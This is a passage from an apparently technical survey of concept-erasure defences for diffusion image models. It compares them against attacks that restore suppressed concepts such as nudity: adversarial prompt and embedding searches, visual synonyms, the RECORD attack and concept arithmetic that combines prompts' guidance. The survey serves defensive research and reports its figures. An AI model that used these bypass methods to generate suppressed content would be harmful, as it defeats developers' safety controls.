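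Cai and colleagues then group these differences with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, into 16 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which stands for one form of the concept. The denoising network takes text embeddings, so for each prototype they optimise a set of artificial token embeddings until CLIP places them in the same direction as the cluster centre. When a user's prompt arrives, the system picks the prototype $p$ most similar to it and subtracts its guidance:

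$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \beta(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is the noise prediction for the prototype, $\beta$ sets the strength of suppression, and the other terms are ordinary guidance. If no prototype is similar enough, the system subtracts nothing, which protects unrelated requests.

On the 4,703 user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, a detector flagged 35.6% of the unedited model's images as inappropriate, compared with 5.2% of those generated with prototypes. The best earlier method in the comparison, TRCE, was only slightly worse at 5.7%. For sexual content, raising the number of prototypes from 1 to 16 lowered the detection rate, but the images also matched their prompts less well. Artists' styles needed one prototype, and cartoon characters needed two.

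Cai and colleagues also tested three existing sets of adversarial prompts. Attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again apparently per prompt, fell from 71.3%, 91.3% and 63.8% to 6.7%, 14.5% and 13.3%. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, they fell from 65%, 72% and 60% to 31%, 9% and 8%, which is encouraging. But none of these prompts were written to evade the prototypes. An attacker who knew about the prototypes could target an obvious weakness, since a prompt whose text embedding resembles no prototype gets no suppression.

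### A graph of words

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, search for neighbours by following chains of association. They build a graph in which each node is a token from the text encoder's vocabulary, and an edge joins two tokens whose embeddings are similar enough. In crowded parts of the vocabulary the required similarity is higher, so that closely packed words do not all link up. Starting from the target, GrOCE considers only tokens within two edges of it and scores them with

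$$s = \exp(-\varphi L)\,Y.$$

$Y$ is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, $L$ is the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the edges, and $\varphi$ sets how far the score spreads. A token connected to the target by several short paths scores higher than one connected by a single weak link. The target and the eight highest-scoring tokens form a cluster, which for "bear" includes words such as "grizzly" and "panda". GrOCE then deletes every token too strongly associated with the cluster from the user's prompt and passes the rest to the model.

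With the cartoon dog Snoopy as the target, GrOCE lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the concept, from 28.63 to 16.92. The next best method reached 20.12. For three other cartoon characters, Han and colleagues report a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of exactly 0. FID measures how much two sets of images differ, so the characters' images didn't change. GrOCE never alters the model, so a prompt produces the same image as before if GrOCE deletes nothing from it. The result therefore shows only that the words in those prompts did not count as part of Snoopy's cluster. Identifying the cluster correctly is the hard part, and when Han and colleagues skipped that step, the FID rose to 426.74.

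GrOCE's graph clusters words by similarity without recording how they are related. Subclasses and siblings therefore fall in the same cluster, so a cluster around "car" might include "bus" along with "automobile". Han and colleagues did not test GrOCE against an attacker; their robustness tests change the image model. Because GrOCE only rewrites prompts, it shares the weaknesses of other prompt filters, and it has nothing to delete when a description avoids every word in the cluster.

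### Visual synonyms

Some prompts are far from the target concept in the text encoder's embedding space but still produce images that look like it. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts visual synonyms. For example, a description of a pony in striped body paint might be a visual synonym for a zebra. A search among nearby words or embeddings can easily miss such a prompt because the resemblance appears only during image generation.

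AEGIS searches for the target concept in the model's attention layers. Each layer has several heads, which compute attention separately and whose results are added together. Huang and colleagues compared each head's output for a given prompt with its output for a reference prompt that names the target openly. Early in generation, visual synonyms scored about the same as harmless prompts, but in the middle steps their scores moved towards those of explicit prompts.

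To find the heads responsible, the researchers fitted a Lasso model, a regression that keeps only the most informative inputs by setting most coefficients to zero. In this regression, about 10% of the heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 accounted for nearly 70% of the unsafe content. As a check, the researchers took the 100 strongest responses of the top five heads for violence and found that 96 came from unsafe prompts, compared with 19 for five random heads.

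During generation, AEGIS pushes the output $v$ of each selected head away from the direction $\hat{a}$ of the reference prompt:

$$v' = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\hat{a}, \qquad \omega = \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\cos(v,\hat{a})}{\beta}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the maximum strength. The factor $\omega$ is 0 when the head's output has no similarity to the reference and rises to 1 once the similarity reaches $\beta$. A picture of chopped tomatoes, which shares a knife and the colour red with violent images, should therefore get only a slight push.

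On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS cut the success rate of visual synonyms from 98% of images to 3% for nudity, and from 65% to 0% for violence. It also cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity from 94% to 9%, although Huang and colleagues had not used those prompts to choose the heads. Pushing random heads also cut the rates to about zero, but it severely degraded the images, giving an FID above 260, compared with 69 for AEGIS on nudity. AEGIS protects the newer FLUX.1 much less well. Visual synonyms still succeeded in 39.7% of images for nudity, down from 85.4%, and in 26.3% for violence, down from 57.9%.

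Finding the right heads may explain less of this success than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues also retrained older methods on visual synonyms. ESD's rate for nudity dropped from 79.8% to 0%, though its images got slightly worse. AdvUnlearn, which already trains against adversarial prompts, went from 17% to 0%, and its image quality scores improved. For nudity at least, training on visual synonyms may matter as much as where in the network the method acts.

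AEGIS is the only method in this group that its developers tested against an attacker who knew the defence. The attacker had white-box access and optimised a few tokens at the end of each prompt to make the selected heads respond less while keeping the prompt's embedding close to the original. The heads did respond less, but almost none of the images were unsafe. This is useful evidence, but the attack was limited. Its objective contained no term for the image itself, and the more it suppressed the heads, the further the prompt moved from its original meaning. An attacker who optimised directly for an image containing the target concept would be a harder test.

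Similarity measures also cannot settle whether a visual synonym should be suppressed. Someone who asks for a pony in striped body paint may want exactly that. If the image is indistinguishable from one of a zebra, the developer must either refuse a harmless request or allow an image that looks like the target concept.

### Choosing the anchor

RealEra, UCE and many other methods redirect the target to an anchor, and the choice of anchor also affects neighbouring concepts. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of anchor on ten targets with the same suppression method. Anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least and did little damage to other concepts. Unrelated anchors suppressed it better but did the most damage, both to close neighbours and to concepts in general.

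The best compromise was a sibling concept that lacks the target's defining attributes. For a zebra, "horse" shares the general class but not the stripes, while "striped wild horse" would overlap too much and "teapot" would be too distant. In the closed-form edit, a distant anchor requires a larger change $d$, part of which also affects every word near the target.

The ranking depends on Zhang and colleagues' score, which rewards suppression only up to a threshold and after that counts only the damage to other concepts. This is reasonable if users make ordinary requests. A developer who expects attacks might want to suppress the target well past the threshold, and could then prefer a more distant anchor. The experiments involved no attacker, so they don't show whether a more distant anchor would be better in that case.

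Some targets are more sensitive to the choice of anchor than others. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 artists' styles, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, moving one cross-attention layer at a time from the edited model into the original to measure how much suppression each layer carried over. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the suppression, which succeeded with most anchors. For styles and objects, the effect was spread over more layers and varied more with the anchor. The same pattern appeared within a category, where the effect for "dog" was spread over more layers than for "corgi" and was more sensitive to the anchor. This is a correlation, but it may help explain why suppressing a broad word such as "vehicle" worked so badly in the side-effects study.

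SELECT applies these findings in a procedure that a developer can run before using another suppression method. A language model proposes siblings of the target, and two numerical tests rank them. One measures how strongly a candidate overlaps with the contexts in which the target appears, and the other measures how well it fits the original prompt. The top candidate becomes the anchor, the concept to which the target is redirected, and the other good candidates go on the list of concepts to preserve.

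### Protecting harmless neighbours

Shi and colleagues build the protection into the edit itself, in a method called NLCE. Its candidates are the titles of Wikipedia articles, from which it drops abstract and rarely viewed ones before the final ranking by visual similarity. Let $P_F$ be a matrix that extracts the part of an embedding lying in the target's directions, and $P_N$ the equivalent for the selected neighbours. NLCE multiplies the key and value matrices by

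$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F,$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The second term removes the target's part, with strength $\beta$. The third takes that same part, keeps only what also lies in the neighbours' directions, and returns it with strength $\gamma$. If the target is "zebra", the edit should remove what is particular to zebras and give back what zebras share with horses. Two further stages use the attention maps to find places in the picture where the target is still forming, and then set the network's features there to zero.

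NLCE was tested on flower species and dog breeds, where the concepts to preserve are all siblings of the target. Scores are relative to the original model, which counts as 100%. When the target was a flower called alpine sea holly, it never appeared in NLCE's images, and NLCE kept 82.1% accuracy on other flowers, compared with 58.7% for MACE and 64.9% for RECE. When the target was the Chesapeake Bay retriever, NLCE kept 79.1% accuracy on other breeds, compared with 61.5% for RECE, but the retriever still appeared in 16% of NLCE's images and in none of RECE's.

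The trade-off is sharper when ten breeds are suppressed at once. MACE cut the targets to 0.4% of images, but its accuracy on other breeds was only 1.5%. NLCE kept 91.9% accuracy on the other breeds but left the targets in 26.8% of images. Shi and colleagues consider NLCE's result the better balance, and it clearly is for a user who wants pictures of dogs.

The main experiments include no attack, but an attacker would hardly need one at a rate of 26.8%. If each image had that chance of showing the requested breed, ten plain requests by name would have about a 96% chance of producing it at least once. When there are several targets, NLCE also checks the prompt for each one by matching words and embeddings, and applies only the edits for the targets it detects. If a description of a target gets past this check, the model generates the image without the edit for that target.

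## Does training against adversarial prompts close the remaining gaps?

The methods in the previous section choose which neighbouring concepts to suppress before they edit the model, so they miss any that their developers did not find. Adversarial training uses the edited model to find more of them. After a developer suppresses "airplane", for example, an algorithm searches for an input that still makes the edited model draw airplanes, trains the model against that input, and repeats the search on the new version. Researchers had long trained image classifiers this way, and *Receler* (2023) was an early method that did the same for concept suppression.

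### AdvUnlearn and the two-level objective

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, wrote this procedure as two nested problems. Their method, AdvUnlearn, looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r \in R}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, r)\rVert^2\big],$$

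where $c^*$ is the solution of an inner problem:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $c$ is the prompt for the target and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The inner problem simulates the attack by searching for a small addition to $c$ that makes the edited network predict the same noise as the original network predicts for $c$ alone. If the two predictions match throughout generation, the edited model produces the image that the original would have produced.

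The defender solves the outer problem, which has two terms. The first applies ESD's training loss to $c^*$ instead of to the target's name, which teaches the network to steer away from the target when given $c^*$. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the network's predictions for a list $R$ of harmless prompts close to the original ones. For $R$, Zhang and colleagues used 243 prompts about ordinary objects, after using a language model to remove any related to the target.

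Training alternates between the two problems for 1,000 iterations, each with 30 steps to improve $c^*$ followed by one model update. The search can follow gradients because it changes token embeddings, which are continuous, rather than whole words.

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on nudity with UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that optimises an addition to each test prompt. The attack's success rates are percentages of prompts, and a lower FID means better images.

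| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | none | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training, no preservation term | U-Net | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

In the U-Net, the preservation term repaired most of the damage to image quality but also undid about 70% of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead worked much better. The preservation term is just as necessary there, because ESD without it stopped nearly every attack by ruining the images.

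With the text-encoder version, the attack succeeded on 2% of prompts for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% with ESD. A developer can also move the trained encoder into other models that use the same text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the attack's success rate for nudity from 95.7% to 16.2%, but in DreamShaper, a customised model, only from 90.1% to 61.3%.

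The nested search is slow, taking about 79 seconds per iteration. A version with a single search step took 12 seconds, but the attack then succeeded on 28.9% of prompts instead of 21.1%.

### Searching first, then editing once

AdvUnlearn changes the model after every search, so each update responds to the latest adversarial input. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates searching from erasing. The first stage, "search thoroughly enough", uses adversarial training only to find inputs that bring the target back. The second, "robustly erase once", suppresses the target in a single round of fine-tuning, with an objective that also includes an anchor concept. For "airplane", the first stage would collect inputs that still produce airplanes, and the second would steer the model away from airplanes and towards something like "bird". Limiting the final edit to one round should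 do less damage to other concepts.

STEREO's search uses concept inversion, a technique that learns an artificial token embedding for the target from example pictures. This makes it unusually resistant to attackers who use the same technique, while AdvUnlearn remains vulnerable to them. *SuMa* (2025) reports the same contrast but notes that STEREO's resistance comes with lower image quality. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also found that STEREO substantially damaged concepts it should have preserved. The paper suggests adding STEREO's first stage to other suppression methods, which could keep the thorough search but use a gentler edit.

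### Letting meaning guide the search

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, traced much of the drawback of adversarial training to its inner search. The search optimizes an average over many noise samples and denoising steps, which would take too long to compute accurately at every search step. AdvUnlearn therefore uses one new sample per step, and a method called R.A.C.E. uses the same sample throughout. With so few samples, a search can end on an embedding that fits those samples but represents the target poorly.

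Their own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample and adds a term for meaning. The inner search minimises

$$\lVert n - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{adv}})\rVert^2 + \lambda\big[1 - \cos\big(T(c), T(c_{\text{adv}})\big)\big],$$

where $n$ is the noise in the sample, $c_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial embedding, $T$ is the original text encoder, and $\lambda$ is the weight on meaning. The first part rewards an embedding that helps the edited model reconstruct the target. The second rewards one that the original encoder places in nearly the same direction as the target.

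Yin and colleagues tested this on three partly edited models, generating images from the embeddings that each kind of search found. The average CLIP score for the target was 26.22 with 100 samples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. Adding the meaning term to the single-sample search raised the score to 24.73, almost as high as with ten samples. But it only raised the images' similarity to those from the 100-sample search from 0.606 to 0.614. The guided search finds clearer examples of the target, but apparently not a much fuller range.

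The outer step of S-GRACE trains only the text encoder. It moves each adversarial embedding away from the target's original meaning but penalises moving it far from its own original meaning, so that the edited model draws something related rather than arbitrary. A third term keeps the encoder's output fixed for prompts suggested by a language model, which name things that often appear with the target but are not part of it. S-GRACE uses 32 adversarial embeddings in total, compared with 800 for AdvUnlearn.

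Yin and colleagues compared training time with results on nudity. The attack is again UnlearnDiffAtk, with success as a percentage of prompts.

| Method | Training time (minutes) | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | none | 100 | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 40 | 80.00 | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| RECE | under 1 | 65.49 | 14.45 | 30.95 |
| Receler | 90 | 42.25 | 14.10 | 31.02 |
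| STEREO | 40 | 30.99 | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1,170 | 21.13 | 15.04 | 29.30 |
| S-GRACE | 4 | 12.68 | 15.01 | 29.44 |

S-GRACE cuts training time by 90% compared with STEREO and by more than 99% compared with AdvUnlearn. It is also the most robust method in the table, but its images match their prompts less well than those of any other method except AdvUnlearn. A developer who cares mostly about ordinary users might still prefer Receler.

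The meaning term accounts for much of the robustness. Without it, the attack succeeded on 73.9% of prompts. Giving it too much weight also weakened the defence, with the attack succeeding on 37.3%. When Yin and colleagues removed the term that protects other prompts, the success rate fell to 0%, but the FID rose to 87.27, and they point out that a model that cannot produce coherent pictures is trivially robust.

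S-GRACE works less well on broad targets. The attack still succeeded on 37.6% of prompts for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity, because the search kept drifting away from the concept. Concept inversion still defeats S-GRACE in most cases.

### Changing what the model steers away from

The methods described so far search for better inputs to train on. Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026) also search for a better description of what the network should avoid. Their method, AEGIS, is unrelated to the method of the same name that Huang and colleagues built around attention heads.

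ESD steers the network away from only the target's name, and Li and colleagues argue that one name can lie far from the centre of a concept. They suppressed "nudity" with ESD and compared the network's noise predictions before and after. The predictions changed clearly for "nudity" and "naked", but much less for related words such as "erotic".

Their adversarial erasure target is an embedding $c'$ that replaces the name in ESD's formula. The algorithm updates $c'$ throughout training to reduce

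$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c)\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the distance to the edited network's current prediction for the target, and the second measures the distance to the original network's prediction. A sum of two squared distances is smallest at the midpoint, so $c'$ follows the point halfway between the two predictions as the model changes. Li and colleagues interpret that point as close to the concept's centre, which is debatable. With the new target, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity prompts fell from 76.1% to 26.1% for ESD, and from 64.8% to 5.6% for the U-Net version of AdvUnlearn.

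This AEGIS penalises any distance between the new weights and the original ones, so it does not need a list of harmless prompts to preserve. When an erasure update would increase that distance, the algorithm removes some of the component of the update that would increase it. It removes little at first, so that the concept can be suppressed, and more later.

With the full AEGIS method, the attack succeeded on 8.5% of prompts, and the FID was 17.43. Li and colleagues compare this with 64.8% for AdvUnlearn, but they used its weaker U-Net version. The attack succeeded on 21.1% of prompts against the text-encoder version in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so AEGIS improves on both versions for nudity. For churches, AEGIS and the text-encoder version are equal at 6%, and for Van Gogh's style AdvUnlearn does better, at 2% against 12%. Results also vary between studies. Li and colleagues measured 14.1%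 for STEREO on nudity, less than half the rate that Yin and colleagues found, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The stronger argument for AEGIS is that it edits the U-Net. Restoring the original text encoder would undo AdvUnlearn or S-GRACE, but not AEGIS. AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the attack succeeded on 26.8% of prompts for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh's style.

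### TEA: alignment without a search

TEA, an August 2026 method by Farashah and colleagues, fine-tunes the text encoder without adversarial prompts. It trains on pairs of target and anchor prompts, such as "a zebra near a river" and "a horse near a river".

A second network, the discriminator, is trained to classify each token's embedding as coming from a target prompt or an anchor prompt. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, while a preservation loss keeps the anchor prompts' embeddings close to the original ones. The training is adversarial in the sense that the two networks compete, but neither searches for prompts that bring back the target concept.

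Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound on the concept risk:

$$R_{\text{target}}(M') \le R_{\text{anchor}}(M') + \tfrac{1}{2}d_H.$$

The two risks are those of the edited model $M'$ on target prompts and on anchor prompts. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}d_H$ is the largest difference that any classifier in a chosen class can find between the two sets of embeddings. Suppose the best classifier labels 60% of target prompts and 55% of anchor prompts as "zebra". If anchor prompts never produce zebras, target prompts can produce them at most 5% of the time, because the image generator receives only the embeddings and a difference they no longer contain cannot affect its output.

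The bound holds on average over prompts like those in the target set. It does not apply to a single prompt that an attacker chose for being unusual, so evidence for robustness has to come from experiments.

To suppress nudity, TEA needed 250 prompt pairs and five seconds of training. On three sets of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity still appeared in an average of 1.14% of cases with TEA and 1.38% with AdvUnlearn, which is practically the same. TEA's advantages are its modest training requirements and somewhat better images, with a CLIP score of 30.72, compared with 29.17 for AdvUnlearn and 31.45 for the unedited model.

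Farashah and colleagues also applied the discriminator only to the words that named the target. One of the three attack sets then succeeded on 28.3% of prompts, up from 1.2%. The text encoder spreads information between tokens, so in a prompt that mentions a zebra and then a river, "river" can carry traces of the zebra, and editing only "zebra" leaves those traces in place.

TEA also works on newer models, on which most of the other methods in this section have not been tested. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the average attack success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, compared with 24.9% for the better of two competing methods, but it reduced image quality more than either of them. Farashah and colleagues then loaded the trained encoders into FLUX.1 without further training, and the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining successes were pictures of clothed people that the nudity detector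 had wrongly flagged.

### The RECORD objection

Adversarial training can close the gaps only if training on the inputs it finds also protects against the ones it misses. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it does. The paper introduces RECORD, a white-box attack that starts from random text and gradually changes it until the edited model's noise predictions resemble the original model's predictions for the target.

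The tests used 500 images for each target, ten from each of 50 prompts. Against the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn, RECORD produced churches in 57.0% of images, compared with 7.0% and 1.4% for two older attacks. It also recovered Van Gogh's style in 33.0% of images, parachutes in 35.6% and garbage trucks in 50.0%. The 39.2% rate for nudity is little evidence of the attack's effect, because the rate was 38.4% without any attack.

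A second experiment helps explain why the attack works so well. Beerens and colleagues searched directly for embeddings that would recall Van Gogh's style from a model edited with ESD, starting some searches close to the target's prompt and others far away. In every region they sampled, they found an embedding near the starting point that brought the style back. They report the same result for the other edited models.

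RECORD's successful prompts stay far from the target's prompt, which is a serious problem for a defence that covers only nearby prompts. AdvUnlearn's inner search allows only small additions to the target's prompt. S-GRACE's meaning term pulls its search towards the target even more strongly, which makes the search efficient but narrows what it finds. Neither search is likely to reach the regions where RECORD's prompts lie.

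The 57% result for churches came from prompts that passed through the edited encoder, so it is not answered by the reply that users type words and cannot enter arbitrary embeddings. That reply matters most for defences that edit only the text encoder. They leave the image generator unchanged, so some embedding will always make it produce the target, but an attacker able to supply that embedding could simply restore the original encoder.

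Adversarial training could still close the gaps if many of the inputs that recall a suppressed concept share the same cause, as they may. Suppose a model draws an airplane whenever $w \cdot x$ exceeds some threshold, where $x$ is the prompt's embedding and $w$ is a fixed direction. A modest step along $w$ from any starting point will produce an airplane, so every randomly chosen embedding has one nearby that recalls the concept. Yet a developer can block all of these embeddings by removing $w$. If a real model depends on only a few such directions, a few rounds of search could find them all, but if the relevant directions change from one region of the embedding space to another, each round fixes only one region.

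The experiments by Beerens and colleagues do not settle which is closer to the truth. RECORD succeeded less often against AdvUnlearn than against ESD for Van Gogh's style (33.0% of images versus 64.0%), churches (57.0% versus 75.2%) and parachutes (35.6% versus 44.6%), but more often for garbage trucks (50.0% versus 38.8%). Training near the target therefore seems to give some protection elsewhere, though not reliably.

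Developers can also widen the search. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) warns that an edit may act mainly as a filter on inputs near the target's name. It recommends restarting the search from random points to find varied embeddings that lie far from that name but still produce the target.

PARSE, the method in Saha, Anguluri and Gaur's *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), comes closest to using the idea of shared directions. It repeatedly searches the edited model for an embedding that recalls the target. It takes the direction that this embedding adds to the cross-attention values, subtracts the parts that earlier rounds have covered or that the concepts to preserve also use, and removes the remainder if it is large enough. Each round can therefore block every input that relies on the same direction. But if an embedding recalls zebras entirely through directions that the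 model needs for horses, nothing remains after the subtraction, so PARSE does not block that embedding.

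## Can prompts combined in one generation rebuild a suppressed concept?

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist single inputs that restore the suppressed concept. A user who controls the denoising loop can instead combine several inputs, none of which has to restore the concept alone. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) shows that adding and subtracting the guidance from a few ordinary prompts can restore a concept that an edit has suppressed. The attack needs no optimisation, but each added prompt requires one extra noise prediction per denoising step.

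### How the arithmetic works

Let $g^*(c)$ be the guidance that the original model computes for a concept $c$ at one denoising step. The argument starts from the observation that, for some concepts, the guidance for a combination is close to the sum of the guidance for its parts. Petsiuk and Saenko give the example of "sports car", which behaves much like "car" plus "fast".

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Guidance is proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$, where $x$ is the noisy image and $c$ is the concept, so it gives the direction in which to change $x$ to make $c$ a more likely description of the image. If two concepts are independent given $x$, then $p(c_1, c_2 \mid x) = p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x)$, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

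The argument also assumes that an edit changes the model most at the target and less further away. Petsiuk and Saenko write the edited model's guidance as

$$g(c) = L(c)\,y_0 + (1-L(c))\,g^*(c), \qquad L(c) = \exp(-\text{distance}/s).$$

Here $y_0$ is the guidance the edit trains the model to give for the target. Methods with an anchor use the anchor's guidance, while ESD uses the target's own guidance with the sign reversed. $L(c)$ is how much of the original guidance for $c$ the edit has replaced, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The distance is between $c$ and the target in the text encoder's embedding space, and $s$ sets how far the edit reaches (not the guidance scale here).

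Suppose the target $t$ is "zebra". The attacker picks an unrelated concept $d$, such as a cake, and a mixture $m$ that works a zebra into the cake. If guidance adds up, then $g^*(m) = g^*(t) + g^*(d)$. Subtracting the edited model's guidance for the cake from its guidance for the mixture gives

$$g(m) - g(d) = (1-L(m))\,g^*(t) + \big(L(m)-L(d)\big)\big(y_0 - g^*(d)\big).$$

The first term is the original zebra guidance, somewhat weakened, and the rest is unwanted residue. When $m$ and $d$ are both far from "zebra", $L(m)$ and $L(d)$ are close to zero, and the difference is almost exactly the guidance that the edit was meant to remove. The attacker adds this difference to the guidance from an ordinary prompt, and that prompt determines the rest of the picture.

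The prompt for the mixture still mentions a zebra, so a prompt filter could catch it. The edit to the weights fails because it changes the model's response near "zebra" but leaves the components of that response available elsewhere.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the mixture lies at distance 2 from "zebra" and the cake at distance 3. We compare an edit with a short reach ($s = 1$) to one with a long reach ($s = 4$).

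| Reach of the edit | Mixture altered, $L(m)$ | Cake altered, $L(d)$ | Zebra guidance recovered | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.865 | 0.086 |
| $s = 4$ | 60.7% | 47.2% | 0.393 | 0.134 |

A direct request for a zebra recovers none of the original zebra guidance under either edit, since $L$ is 1 at distance zero. The difference recovers 86.5% of it from the narrow edit but only 39.3% from the wide one. However, the wide edit is less specific, as it also replaces 47% of the guidance for cakes, an unrelated concept.

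A wider edit may not weaken the attack enough, because the attacker also chooses the weights. Multiplying the difference by about 2.5 restores the zebra guidance to full strength under the wide edit and raises the residue to 0.34. In this example, the residue stays below half the size of the zebra component however wide the edit is. In theory, then, a wider edit makes the recovered signal less clean but does not remove it. In practice, large weights distort images, which limits how much an attacker can increase them.

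Petsiuk and Saenko did not measure how $L$ falls with distance from the target. They infer the decay from the training objective, which applies only at or near the target. The side-effects study by Saha and colleagues gives some independent support, because suppression there also weakened with distance. The exact formula is less reliable, because a single number $L(c)$ usually cannot satisfy an equation between vectors. The model is therefore better for predicting which way an effect goes than how large it is.

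### The experiments

Petsiuk and Saenko tested several hand-written attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five random seeds per prompt. For nudity, they attacked models edited with ESD, UCE and Selective Amnesia, a fine-tuning method borrowed from continual learning. They used the 95 prompts most associated with nudity from Schramowski and colleagues' collection of real users' prompts. These prompts contained no attack wording, so any effect came from the extra guidance. A detector counted the images that showed each of three kinds of exposed body part.

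All three edits greatly reduced these counts in ordinary use. The attacks raised them again, in some cases above the level of the unedited model. The comparison with the unedited model is not quite fair, because that model received only the users' prompts, with nothing added to steer it towards nudity. Also, only one of the three attacks used a difference between prompts. The other two added guidance from a broader or narrower term, which the edit had affected less than the target's name. The results still show that the edited models could produce much of the content the edits were meant to remove.

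A second test covered 15 objects and characters, including churches, parachutes, zebras, Snoopy and R2-D2. ChatGPT wrote 20 prompts for each, which gave 100 images per concept in each condition. The researchers attacked ESD, UCE and two versions of AC, one trained for the usual 100 steps and one for 200.

They measured success by taking a percentile $p$ of the unedited model's CLIP scores as a threshold and counting the share of images above it. They didn't use an average score because two mediocre images can have the same average as one clear zebra and one irrelevant picture. By construction, the unedited model scores about 40% at $p = 0.6$ and 10% at $p = 0.9$, so an edited model that reached 20% at $p = 0.6$ would pass the threshold half as often as the original.

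The attacks raised the average rate over the 15 concepts for every method and at every threshold. AC trained for 100 steps was the most vulnerable, and training it for 200 steps made it less so. ESD and UCE resisted best, but the attacks still multiplied their rates, sometimes producing several high-scoring images where ordinary use had produced none. The paper shows these rates only in charts, so they are hard to compare with the success rates of other attacks. The measure may also overstate the success of one attack, which used written text as an unrelated concept, because CLIP can respond to the word "zebra" in a picture as well as to the animal.

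The methods that resisted the attacks better also did more damage to related concepts. After suppressing R2-D2, Petsiuk and Saenko prompted the models for C-3PO, the other robot from the same films. The ESD model produced less detailed images and often failed to draw C-3PO, and the UCE model put gold textures in most backgrounds. AC with 200 steps kept the most detail but was the most vulnerable of the three. The distance model predicts this trade-off, but the evidence is only a few sample images, and the methods differ in more than how far their suppression extends.

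Another attack subtracts the anchor's guidance from the target's. If the edit replaced "zebra" with "horse" and left "horse" itself unchanged, then

$$g(t) - g(a) = (1-L(t))\,\big(g^*(t) - g^*(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the anchor. An edit that is 90% complete at the target therefore still gives a tenth of the original difference between a zebra and a horse, with no residue, and the attacker can amplify it. If suppression at the target were complete, as the exponential formula assumes, the result would be zero. The attack nevertheless brought zebras back from the model edited with 100 steps of AC, so that edit was incomplete even at the target's own name.

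Petsiuk and Saenko recommend a broader class as the anchor, such as "robot" for R2-D2, because subtracting "robot" also subtracts much of R2-D2. This conflicts with the SELECT experiments, in which anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least. A developer may have to choose between an anchor that suppresses the target well in ordinary requests and one that resists subtraction.

### What the attack depends on

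Petsiuk and Saenko say only that guidance adds up "for some points". The guidance for "hot dog", for example, is presumably not the sum of the guidance for "hot" and the guidance for "dog". The independence condition is also doubtful for a zebra worked into a cake, where the same shape has to be both zebra and cake. The two assumptions are also in tension, because a mixture far from "zebra" is less affected by the edit but may also contain less of the zebra. When the researchers added a mixture without subtracting the unrelated concept, some images showed a cake and no target.

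These difficulties limit Petsiuk and Saenko's attacks more than they would limit an adaptive attacker's. Petsiuk and Saenko picked a few unrelated concepts by hand, used the same ones for every target, and did not search for the best ones. Their results are probably closer to a lower bound on how well such attacks can work.

A firmer limit on all combined-prompt attacks is the access they need. The difference attack needs both positive and negative weights. Existing software allows this on a private copy of the model, and Petsiuk and Saenko point to multi-prompt features in hosted services from Midjourney and Stability AI. The same access lets a user drop or cancel the correction in Safe Latent Diffusion, so they left that method out of their tests. They advise also keeping output filters for high-risk uses.

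As a lasting defence, Petsiuk and Saenko suggest changing the model's response to all concepts instead of only those near the target. What kind of global change matters a great deal. A poster by Petsiuk and Saenko illustrates the idea with a model that subtracts the zebra guidance from every prompt, so that $g(c) = g^*(c) - g^*(t)$. But the attacker uses a difference between two prompts, and a shift that is the same for both cancels out:

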